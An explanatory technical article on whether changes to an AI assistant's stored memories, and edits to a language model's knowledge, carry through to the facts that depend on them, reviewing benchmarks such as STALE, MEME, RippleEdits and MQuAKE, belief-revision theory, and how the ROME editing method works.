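# Measuring whether memory updates propagate through an AI assistant's reasoning

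## What does it mean for a memory change to propagate?

An AI assistant with long-term memory carries information about its user from one conversation to the next and draws on it in later answers. Some of that information goes out of date. People move house, change jobs, give up a diet, or ask the assistant to forget something they told it. A fact that changes often takes others with it: somebody who moves to another city has a new address, but also a new commute, and any advice that the assistant built on the old address no longer fits. Propagation is the revision of those other beliefs, and of the assistant's behaviour, that a changed or deleted fact calls for. ("Belief" is the research literature's word for a statement that the system treats as true when it produces an answer. It implies nothing about a mind.)

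Researchers test for propagation by changing one fact and then asking about a different one. They first tested language models this way in work on knowledge editing, which means changing a fact a model holds without fully retraining it. In that work, the further changes that an edit implies are called ripple effects. In 2026, several groups built tests of the same kind for assistants that remember their users.

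### Where the information sits

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, sorts the memory of language models into three types. The first is information in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The fact that Portland is in Oregon is probably stored there. The second is information in the context window, the text available to the model while it answers. The third is information stored outside the model. The relevant part here is the memory store, which holds the records that an assistant keeps and consults in later sessions.

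These places behave very differently when a fact changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can delete a fact from a model's weights the way they can delete a row from a database. The context window is easy to change, but it empties at the end of the session, and models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long context. The memory store is the part that a person or program can open, read and correct, which is why *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, describes it as an explicit and inspectable layer.

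*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts the arrangement into a formula, which looks roughly like this:

y ~ f_θ( φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

Here o is what the assistant currently observes (such as the user's message), s is any other state it carries, M is the memory store, and ψ fetches the records in M that match a query q. The sign ⊕ joins the two parts, often by pasting the records into the prompt. The model f, with weights θ, then produces the output y. When the user moves house, θ does not change. In any later session, the move can affect the answer only through ψ, so a corrected record has no effect if the search fails to return it.

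The same fact is often stored in several places, which complicates propagation. A derived copy is a summary, note or profile entry that the system makes from an earlier record and stores separately. For example, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the sources the assistant can draw on, and describes a memory summary on top of them. An address a user mentions once may end up in the chat, in a saved memory made from the chat, and in the summary. Deleting the chat does not automatically delete the saved memory.

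The memory system, the software that manages stored records, does four things. It writes records, usually by having a language model condense a conversation into short statements. It retrieves them, often by looking for records whose meaning resembles the current request. It updates them, which may mean overwriting the old value, marking it inactive, or keeping both values as dated versions. It also deletes them. Deletion differs from forgetting, which *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean that a record is less likely to be retrieved but remains in storage in some form.

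Fewer studies address updating and forgetting than retrieval and writing. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent memory and related topics by the operations each one covers, and counted 269 for retrieval, 200 for writing, 127 for updating and 66 for forgetting. They add that the hard part of an update is reaching every record derived from the old value, since changing the record itself is close to an ordinary write.

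### A move from Seattle to Portland

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, gives the example of a user who tells the assistant that they live in Seattle and later mentions getting the utilities connected in a newly rented Portland apartment. Suppose the memory store also holds the user's 35-minute commute, a recommendation for a gym near home, a peanut allergy, and a list of past addresses. Suppose too that the user once said that if they ever took a job in Portland, they would rent a place ten minutes' walk from the office, and that they have now done so.

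| Record in the memory store | What the move should do to it |
|---|---|
| Commute takes 35 minutes | Takes a new value: ten minutes on foot |
| Recommended gym, near the Seattle home | Becomes uncertain: nothing in the store points to a gym in Portland |
| Peanut allergy | Stays as it is |
| Past addresses | Gain Seattle, which remains true of the past |

The commute and the gym are both dependent memories, because the truth of one and the usefulness of the other depend on another fact. They differ only because of the remark about renting near the office. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems, defines this distinction precisely. Its test conversations come from a graph with arrows from each fact to the facts that depend on it, and some of the dependent facts have a rule for working out their new value. In the task called Cascade, a rule exists and the correct answer after a change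 is the value it gives, while in Absence there is no rule and the correct answer is "uncertain". The same definition applies at each further step, so one change can affect a chain of several facts.

Without the remark about the office, the commute also becomes uncertain. The assistant should then say that the 35 minutes was for the Seattle address and that it has no figure for Portland. Making up a plausible number would also be a mistake, and one that is harder for the user to notice.

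The old address should no longer guide a search for a dentist, but the user may still need it for a tax form. For this reason Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, distinguish retracting a memory from deleting it. Their system keeps the text of every record and marks it as active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. The Seattle address would be superseded. A claim that rested on it, like the commute, would need verification, and a decision based on that claim would become historical only. The gym could be marked as either needs verification or historical only, depending on whether one reads it as a claim or as a past decision. Either label keeps the assistant from recommending a Seattle gym to someone in Portland, but the ambiguity suggests that the boundary between the two states is partly a matter of convention.

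The correct update also depends on why the fact changed. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a newer state that replaces an older one, a correction by the user, and two statements that are both true in different contexts. If the user writes that they never lived in Seattle and the assistant confused them with someone else, the assistant also has to remove Seattle from the list of past addresses. If they spend weekdays in Portland and weekends in Seattle, it should keep both addresses and the gym. A rule that always favors the newest statement handles only an ordinary move correctly.

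Logicians make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) uses "revision" for new information about the world and "updating" for a world that has changed. Its example is a table on which there is either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that there is a book can conclude that there is no magazine, but someone who learns that a friend has since put a book there cannot. One remedy is to attach a time to every statement, so that "home is Seattle, last year" and "home is Portland, now" do not conflict.

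Often the user never states the change. The user with the new utilities never said that they had left Seattle. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, and they separate conflicts about a single attribute, like this one, from conflicts in which a change to one attribute affects another. In their main example of the second kind, a user who cycles to work every day reports months later that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, so a system has to use common knowledge about broken legs to infer that the user can't cycle to work for now.

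### Storing, retrieving, revising, acting

Four things have to go right between the remark about utilities and a sensible answer the following week, and each can fail on its own.

For a memory change to propagate, the system has to store the new fact, retrieve it when it is relevant, revise the memories that depend on it, and change its behaviour. Suppose an assistant has a record of a user's 35-minute drive to work, and the user then mentions setting up utilities at a new apartment in Portland. If the model that summarizes the conversation treats the utilities as a passing chore, the new address is never stored. Even if it is stored, when the user asks when to leave for work, a search by similarity may well return only the old commute, because the question is worded much more like that record than like a note about an apartment. If both records are retrieved, the model may still repeat the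 35 minutes. Finally, the assistant might correctly answer that the user now walks to work in ten minutes, but still set aside 35 minutes for the drive when asked to plan Monday morning.

That last failure is common enough that Chao and colleagues built their benchmark to catch it. They test a system with three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes the old fact, as in a request for a weekly training plan at "my gym around the corner", and the system has to object. The third mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, and the system can answer correctly only by applying the new fact unprompted. Passing the direct question is weak evidence that a system will pass the other two.

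The four steps do not always come in that order. Some systems could revise dependent memories when they write, so that the store already contains the ten-minute walk before anyone asks. Others leave the old commute in the store and rely on the model to infer the new one when it answers, so the search must retrieve both the new address and the remark about renting near the office. Both designs can produce the right answer, so a tester who inspects only the store would fail the second design unfairly. But when an answer is wrong, the tester cannot tell from the answer alone which step failed. *MEME* therefore traces its failures through separate stages, which it calls encoding, maintenance and retrieval.

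### Too little revision and too much

The obvious error is under-invalidation, where the system keeps a memory that the change should have withdrawn, such as the 35-minute commute. If the assistant instead responds to the move by marking everything about the user as doubtful, including the peanut allergy, it over-invalidates. Over-invalidation is more dangerous here because losing the record of the allergy could put the user in hospital, while a stale gym recommendation only leads to a wasted search.

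A system could easily pass a test that measured only one of these errors. It could avoid under-invalidation by wiping its whole store after every change, or avoid over-invalidation by never revising anything. Wang and colleagues count both errors, scoring a case as over-invalidated if the system withdraws any record outside the correct set, and as under-invalidated if it misses any record inside it.

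Searching for records that resemble the changed one is an unreliable way to find the memories that depend on it. Suppose the user's mother also lives in Seattle, and her address is in the store. That record closely resembles the one that changed, but the user's move doesn't affect it. The gym recommendation does depend on where the user lives, yet it may not contain the word "Seattle". In every test case, Wang and colleagues included a record like the mother's address, close in meaning to the outdated fact but independent of it, to detect systems that withdraw memories based on similarity.

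### Reasons for beliefs, and minimal change

Computer scientists met this problem in the 1970s, when they wrote programs that drew long chains of conclusions from premises that sometimes turned out to be false. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system was an early solution. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes the design, in which one component, the problem solver, draws inferences, and the other records each inference with its justification and marks every statement as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). If a premise goes out, the conclusions that have no other support go out with it. De Kleer warns against confusing a lack of belief in a statement with belief in its negation, a difference that matters in the example of the gym in Portland.

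De Kleer's own version labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The 35-minute commute would carry the label {home in Seattle, office in Seattle}, and the peanut allergy would carry {user reported an allergy}. The program checks whether the current assumptions include everything in at least one of a statement's sets. After the move, the commute fails this check and the allergy passes. The program doesn't need to erase anything, and it can answer a question about last year by running the same check against last year's assumptions.

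The philosophical counterpart is the AGM theory, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences K that already contains all its own logical consequences. Three operations act on the set. Expansion (K + p) adds a sentence p and its consequences, contraction (K ÷ p) removes p, and revision (K * p) adds p while keeping the whole consistent. Revision reduces to the other two:

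K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Revising beliefs to include p means first giving up whatever implies that p is false, then adding p. To accept that home is now Portland, the assistant would first give up whatever implies that home is somewhere else. The guiding principle is minimal change, which means giving up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

The formal rules for minimal change do not fully guard against over-invalidation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an operation can satisfy the AGM postulates for revision and still discard everything except the new sentence and its consequences whenever that sentence contradicts the old set. An assistant that behaved this way would learn about Portland and forget the allergy. Later logicians added conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the change.

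The rules can also preserve too much. One AGM postulate, called recovery, requires that if you remove a belief and then put it back, you also regain every other belief you lost by removing it. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would then restore the belief that she had a son and a daughter, even though the only evidence for it was the novel.

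So the reasons behind a belief matter, and a list of what someone believes leaves them out. A variant of the theory accounts for them by separating basic beliefs from derived ones, which are dropped automatically when their support is lost. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party will not back it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, they would have given the same answers to any question about the party's position or Smith's vote.

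Two memory stores can contain the same record but differ in what it is based on. The assistant might have worked out a 35-minute commute from the user's address, or the figure might be for a company shuttle that the user expects to keep using after the move. Doyle's and de Kleer's programs could tell such cases apart because the problem solver supplied a justification with every conclusion. Memory systems for assistants seldom have comparable information. Ding and colleagues observe that most of them explicitly represent only a record's content, not its origin or what it influenced. Wang and colleagues, who describe their own system as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language, took the links between records from hand-made annotations in their benchmark and left finding those links in raw text to future work. In everyday use no one supplies these annotations, and a record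 that reads "commute: 35 minutes" doesn't show what it is based on.

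## How did knowledge-editing research test for ripple effects?

To test whether a change propagated, a tester must know which other facts it should have affected. Memory records rarely include that information, but public databases do. Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The object of one triple is often the subject of another, so a program can follow the links and list which facts depend on which others. In 2023, two groups used Wikidata to test whether a language model that learns a new fact also updates the facts that follow from it.

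### What the earlier tests checked

Until then, researchers had mostly judged edits with two question sets, zsRE and CounterFact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that both check whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same. CounterFact uses deliberately false edits, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, because a model is unlikely to give such an answer unless the edit worked. It also scores the fluency of the edited model's text.

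A model could pass all of these tests by learning one sentence. After an editor updates it with the footballer Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model might name the new team however the question is worded, and its answer about Poland's population might stay the same. But it might still place Messi in the French league and give France as his country of residence. For the user who moved to Portland, the equivalent would be a test with several questions about the new address and none about the commute.

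### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as a set of facts. They treat the model's knowledge as a collection K of triples (e, r, o), where e is the subject, r the relation and o the object. An edit δ replaces the object:

δ: (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

The ripple effect R(δ) of an edit δ is the set of triples that the model has to add, change or delete in the knowledge graph K to match the world after the edit. The size of that set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, since it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes much less. Because R(δ) can be very large, the RippleEdits benchmark covers only facts within two links of the edited subject or object.

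The edits come in three groups. The first contains 2,000 facts that Wikidata's contributors had added or changed after July 2022, which older models could not have learned. The second contains 1,000 random facts, and the third contains 1,000 facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. (The paper gives the total as 5,000 edits, but these groups add up to 4,000.) For the random and popular groups, a program made each edit false by swapping in another object of the same kind, such as London for Paris as the capital of France. It then generated about 19 to 27 test questions per edit, using rules and sentence templates that the researchers wrote by hand for 54 relations.

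Each question belongs to one of six criteria. The paper illustrates them with an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Generalization | Facts that follow by a logical rule change too | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The edit combines with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
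| Compositionality II | The edit reaches other subjects that lead to the edited one | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe |
| Subject Aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question survive | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
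| Relation Specificity | Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four criteria test whether an edit revises too little, and the last two test whether it revises too much. The Portland commute example is closest to Compositionality I because it combines the new address with another fact the assistant knows about that address.

It is not always obvious which criterion a fact should fall under. The paper's example of a hand-written rule is that siblings have the same mother. If the database already lists different mothers for Carminowe and Prince, then Carminowe's mother, Prince's mother, or the rule has to change. The table's last row assumes that Prince's mother stays the same, which is sensible, but neither the edit nor the principle of minimal change determines this. Cohen and colleagues inspected 200 questions by hand and found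 that the entities fit the relation in all of them (for example, none asked for the capital of Hillary Clinton), but they did not check whether every expected answer follows from its edit.

A model can also fail a question about consequences because it never knew the other facts involved. For example, if an edit changes a person's mother, the model can name the person's new siblings only if it knows the new mother's children. Cohen and colleagues therefore scored only questions whose original answers the model had given correctly before the edit, and only edits that had worked when they asked about the edited fact directly. The first condition, a form of paired control, left only 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

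The second condition makes editing methods harder to compare, because each is scored on its own set of edits. A method that succeeds only on easy edits gets an easier test. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applied RippleEdits to newer models, started with 100 edits but averaged scores over 18 to 99 of them, depending on the experimental condition. It warns against comparing these scores without allowing for the difference in edits.

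Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that change a model's weights. MEND trains a second network to turn the usual training signal into a small, local change. ROME makes what mathematicians call a rank-one update, adding to a weight matrix W the product of a single column u and a single row vᵀ, so that the new matrix is W + uvᵀ. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. The models they edited ranged from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, through GPT-J and LLaMA to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. For GPT-2, averaged over the three groups of edits, the percentages of correct answers on four of the criteria were:

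| Method | Logical Generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last column, which covers facts that the edit should not have changed. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, but afterward it got more than 60% of them wrong. So the methods failed to update consequences of the edit and also damaged the model's knowledge of other facts about the same subject.

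Subject Aliasing was much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Preservation scores were often high too, but that criterion is lenient because any one of the other correct objects counts as a correct answer. Averaged over all six criteria, the weight-editing methods scored between 38% and 66%. ROME did better on larger models. Scores also varied considerably with the popularity of the subject. With ROME on GPT-J, Logical Generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that facts about popular subjects have more consequences that a model can get wrong.

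Researchers read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and editing method and found that the model usually had not repeated its old answer. For LLaMA after a ROME edit, the old answer accounted for 20.5% of failures. In another 45%, the model avoided answering, for example by calling the answer "unknown", and in the rest it gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text. A test that checked only for the old answer would have missed most of these errors.

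RippleEdits counts "unknown" as a failure because every question has a definite answer in the database. In *MEME*'s Absence task, by contrast, "uncertain" is the correct answer.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which they call in-context editing. They left the model's weights unchanged and began the prompt with the new fact, in the form "Imagine that ... would have been the mother of ...", followed by the test question.

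Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results on the benchmark. Averaged over the three groups of edits, it beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. On random facts, LLaMA scored 82.5% with the new fact in the prompt and 48.7% after a ROME edit. The researchers also tested the method on GPT-3, whose weights they could not edit, where it averaged 82.8% for recent facts, 90.3% for random facts and 77.7% for popular ones. LLaMA was not far behind, though it is about 25 times smaller, so model size alone does not explain the difference between the two approaches.

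Even with the prompt, GPT-3 scored only 31% on Logical Generalization for popular subjects, while the smaller LLaMA scored 57.2%. Cohen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to questions of this kind from each model and found that GPT-3 had declined to answer 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%, which may account for much of the gap.

This is also about the easiest version of the task, because the prompt contains a single edit that is always relevant and appears right before the question. An assistant with thousands of records has to find the relevant one first. Still, the comparison shows that these models could often work out the consequences of a fact they had just read, even though an edit to their weights did not lead them to the same conclusions.

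### MQuAKE: asking for the end of the chain

*MQuAKE*, the other 2023 benchmark, focuses on multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts. In its example, an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. The answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should then change too, even though the edit didn't mention a spouse.

A chain is a list of triples in which the object of each is the subject of the next. The benchmark's chains have two, three or four links drawn from 37 common Wikidata relations, and GPT-3.5 generated three wordings of the question for each chain. One chain links the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen to Helsinki, where he worked, Helsinki to Finnish, its official language, and Finnish to Mikael Agricola, whom Wikidata credits with creating it. The edit changes Helsinki's official language to the Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented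 for *The Lord of the Rings*. The model should then answer "Tolkien" when asked who created the official language of the place where Vanhanen worked.

That example comes from the counterfactual part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, whose edits are deliberately false. It has about 9,200 chains with up to four edits each, though most researchers use a subset of 3,000. The temporal part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 chains, each with one edit that reflects a real change. Most of those chains have only two links.

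The benchmark gives three scores. Edit-wise success is the share of edited facts that the model returns when asked directly, as in "What is the official language of Helsinki?" Instance-wise success is the share of chains for which the model returns every fact when asked about each one separately. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of chains for which the model answers the full question correctly in at least one of its three wordings. A model with high instance-wise success and low multi-hop accuracy can usually recall the individual facts but often fails to combine them to answer the full question.

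*MQuAKE* reports that after ROME edits, GPT-J returned about nine in ten of the edited facts and, nearly as often, every individual fact in a chain. But its multi-hop accuracy was 7.6%. GPT-J was not very good at chaining facts before editing, so the fair comparison is with its pre-edit accuracy of 43.4%. Editing reduced that accuracy by more than four fifths.

Multi-hop accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right, and a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023), which presents another editing method, therefore added a stricter score that also requires every intermediate answer to be right. The score works only with methods that make the model write out its steps.

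### MeLLo, a memory store for edits

*MQuAKE* also proposed a method called MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the edits in a separate store, as sentences. To answer a question, it repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes the next simple question in the chain and gives a tentative answer.
2. A search program finds the stored edit closest in meaning to that simple question.
3. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its tentative answer, and adopts the edit's answer if so.
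4. The model uses the result to write the next question, until it reaches the end of the chain.

This is already quite close to how an assistant uses a memory store, and it can fail in the same way, by retrieving the wrong record. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, in a test where one of the edits gives that job to Parag Agrawal. The model tentatively identified the chief executive as Elon Musk. The Agrawal edit was in the store, but the search returned one that made Steve Jobs the chief executive of CBS, because its wording resembled the question. That edit did not contradict the tentative answer, so the model went on to look up Musk's citizenship.

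Storing more edits creates more chances for this kind of mistake. With Vicuna-7B, a small open model, MeLLo scored 20.3% on the counterfactual chains when the store held the edits for one chain, and 10.2% when it held those for all 3,000. On the temporal part, the score fell from 84.4% to 51.3%. The temporal scores are probably higher because the chains are shorter and contain only one edit each.

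### How much do errors in MQuAKE affect the scores?

Some of MQuAKE's answers are wrong, which matters beyond knowledge editing because a later benchmark of assistant memory reuses its data. Zhong and colleagues found five kinds of error in the dataset. The two minor ones are a few duplicate chains and one pair of edits that assign the Ford Mustang to both Nintendo and Fiat.

The most serious error arises when one chain's edit changes another chain's answer. A second chain starts from the Finnish games company Housemarque and also passes through Helsinki and its official language. This chain's edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so its listed answer is Shakespeare. But if the store also contains the edit about the Black Speech, the correct answer is Tolkien, and a system that applies both edits properly is marked wrong. With all 3,000 chains' edits in force, this affects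 998 chains. *DeepEdit* (2024) had already found the same 998 and dropped them from its version of the test.

Edits can spill over in the same way into chains meant to stay unedited. With 100 chains edited, Zhong and colleagues found that this affects 67% of the counterfactual subset and 76% of MQuAKE-T. It has little effect on most published results, because the usual procedure scores only the edited chains. It matters for researchers who also want to measure whether edits damage other answers, as Zhong and colleagues argue everyone should.

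The remaining error is that some questions leave out part of the chain they are meant to test. One chain is about the religion of the theologian Albert Mohler's employer, but all three of its questions ask for Mohler's own religion. By searching for synonyms of each relation, Zhong and colleagues found 672 chains out of 3,000 with information missing from every wording. They note that no list of synonyms is complete, so the true number may be somewhat lower.

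How much these errors change a score depends on the method and the number of active edits. The table compares results before and after the corrections. GWalk, Zhong and colleagues' own method, stores edits as triples and looks up the subject first, then the relation, which avoids the confusion between Twitter and CBS.

| Setting | Method | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 1,000 chains edited | MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.6% |
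| Vicuna-7B, 1,000 chains edited | GWalk | 36.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 chains edited | GWalk | 39.6% | 71.5% |

MeLLo hardly gained, presumably because it was already failing on most of the affected chains. The errors therefore hid much of the difference between a weak method and a strong one. In the last row, almost all of the gain comes from removing the conflicts between edited chains, and its size, about 32 points, is consistent with a third of the dataset's answers being wrong. The results with fewer edits are harder to explain. With 100 chains edited, the same correction raised accuracy on the edited chains from 38% to 70%. Zhong and colleagues had counted only 14 chains with this problem, so something besides the answer key probably changed.

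The main result about weight editing still holds. It was measured by applying the edits for one chain at a time, so the edits for different chains could not interfere with each other. After the audit, the MQuAKE team issued a corrected dataset, and the corrected version of *MQuAKE* reports a fall from 40.5% before editing to 7.4% after ROME, close to the original 43.4% and 7.6%.

### What newer evaluations find

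The 2023 results come from small models that are now several generations old. Changing a model's weights requires access to them, so researchers still run these tests on open models, mostly ones with 6 to 14 billion parameters. Some papers still use GPT-J, including *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026). There is much less evidence about weight edits to the largest current models.

On newer small models, the gap between learning an edit and using it is narrower but still large. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *EditRisk-Bench*, a study of how an attacker might plant false or harmful facts. Their "portability" score measures whether an edit carries over to related questions, and the "locality" score is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same.

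| Model | Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 99.1% | 58.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 72.1% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 87.2% | 53.9% | 50.3% |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 89.6% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 99.4% | 56.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 56.2% | 42.3% |

Before any edit, these models scored between 21% and 26% on both edit success and portability, so part of the portability score does not come from the edits. The locality scores are also poor: in most of these cases, more than half of the unrelated answers changed. (Some researchers use "ripple effect" for exactly this kind of damage, among them Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*. In their usage a good edit has no ripple effect, while in Cohen and colleagues' usage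 a good edit has all of the right ones.)

Mao and colleagues also tested IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt along with worked examples. On Llama 3, IKE succeeded in about 60% of cases, less often than ROME, but its portability was still just over half. When an edit in the prompt succeeded, the model seems to have used it much more reliably than one in its weights.

Researchers have made some progress with weight editing itself. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that repeating the same ROME edit in several layers raises GPT-J's accuracy on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 points. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) jointly edits the related facts in a chain. On 200 MQuAKE questions, its method beat the best earlier one by a relative 9.4%, and the advantage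 grew from 6.3% on two-hop questions to 15.8% on four-hop ones. But its score counts an answer as a success whenever the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model could pass while giving a third answer a higher probability than either, so these figures are not comparable with the 7.6% in *MQuAKE*.

Zhong and colleagues reran several methods on 6,334 chains whose edits do not conflict. With Llama 3 8B, ROME scored below 1% once they had edited 100 chains or more, and MEND fell from 13% to 7% as the number of edits grew. GWalk scored between 67% and 74%. The comparison is a little unfair to weight editing, because ROME was designed for single edits. With 100 chains edited, MEND also did about as badly on the unedited chains as on the edited ones, so failed propagation can't fully explain its low score.

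Methods that keep edits outside the weights also have problems. MeLLo scored at most 2.3% on Llama 3 8B when applied to the 3,000-chain subset, but it scored 40.6% on Qwen2.5 7B with one chain edited. Zhong and colleagues think the models with very low scores failed to follow the format of the examples in the prompt. Methods that paste every edit into the prompt, including Cohen and colleagues' in-context editing, ran out of computer memory with thousands of edits.

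More recent work trains the model for this kind of task. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, argue that weight editing amounts to rote memorization, since an edited model may name the new president of the U.S. but fail when asked about the U.S. leader. They trained Llama 3, Falcon3 and Qwen3 models to reason step by step from edits that a search program retrieves, and report 89% accuracy on reworded questions with 20,000 to 30,000 stored edits. Their training data included 2,000 entries from MQuAKE, which they also used for testing. MQuAKE has only 37 relations, so the models had already seen the form of the test questions in training, even if the questions themselves were new. Zhong and colleagues had raised the same concern about PokeMQA.

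When edits are kept in a store, the chain of searches becomes the weak point. Guo, Sun and colleagues, in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, observe that an early mistake spoils later steps, and Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call the usual step-by-step designs brittle. A search can go wrong even on a fact that nobody edited. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, MeLLo had to find the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. The model correctly answered India at the first step, and no edit concerned the film. But the search returned an edit that made Poland the birthplace of Carnatic music, an Indian tradition, and MeLLo then tried to find the capital of Poland.

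## Why do edits to a model's weights stop short of their consequences?

A model can fail to use an edited fact even when the edit worked, largely because of where and how the editing method writes the fact. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. It passes the hidden states through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds to a token's hidden state both information that a mechanism called attention copies from earlier tokens and the output of a small neural network called an MLP. The layers run in a fixed order, and the model cannot go back to an earlier one while working out its next token.

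### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME after an experiment to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its hidden states. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject's name, which often made the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one hidden state to its original value each time, to see which ones brought back the correct answer ("Seattle" in this example).

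Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs had a much larger effect than attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

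ROME treats one weight matrix W in such an MLP as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject goes in as the key, and the value Wk comes out. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. ROME runs the model on the name "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys, which gives k\*.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower.
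3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\*.

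This design limits propagation in two ways. First, ROME chooses v\* to make the model say "Paris" in response to one prompt, and the search doesn't cover the Space Needle's country or the local currency. Second, the edited layer outputs the new value only when its input is close to k\*. A question that leads to the Space Needle without naming it may never produce such an input.

### Two lookups in a fixed order

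Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how unedited models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They call the intermediate answer, John Lennon, the bridge entity. To find where it appears, they copied hidden states into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the last token of "the performer of Imagine". The final answer appeared around layer 17, at the last token of the prompt. So the model finds the bridge entity in its early layers and looks up a fact about it in later ones.

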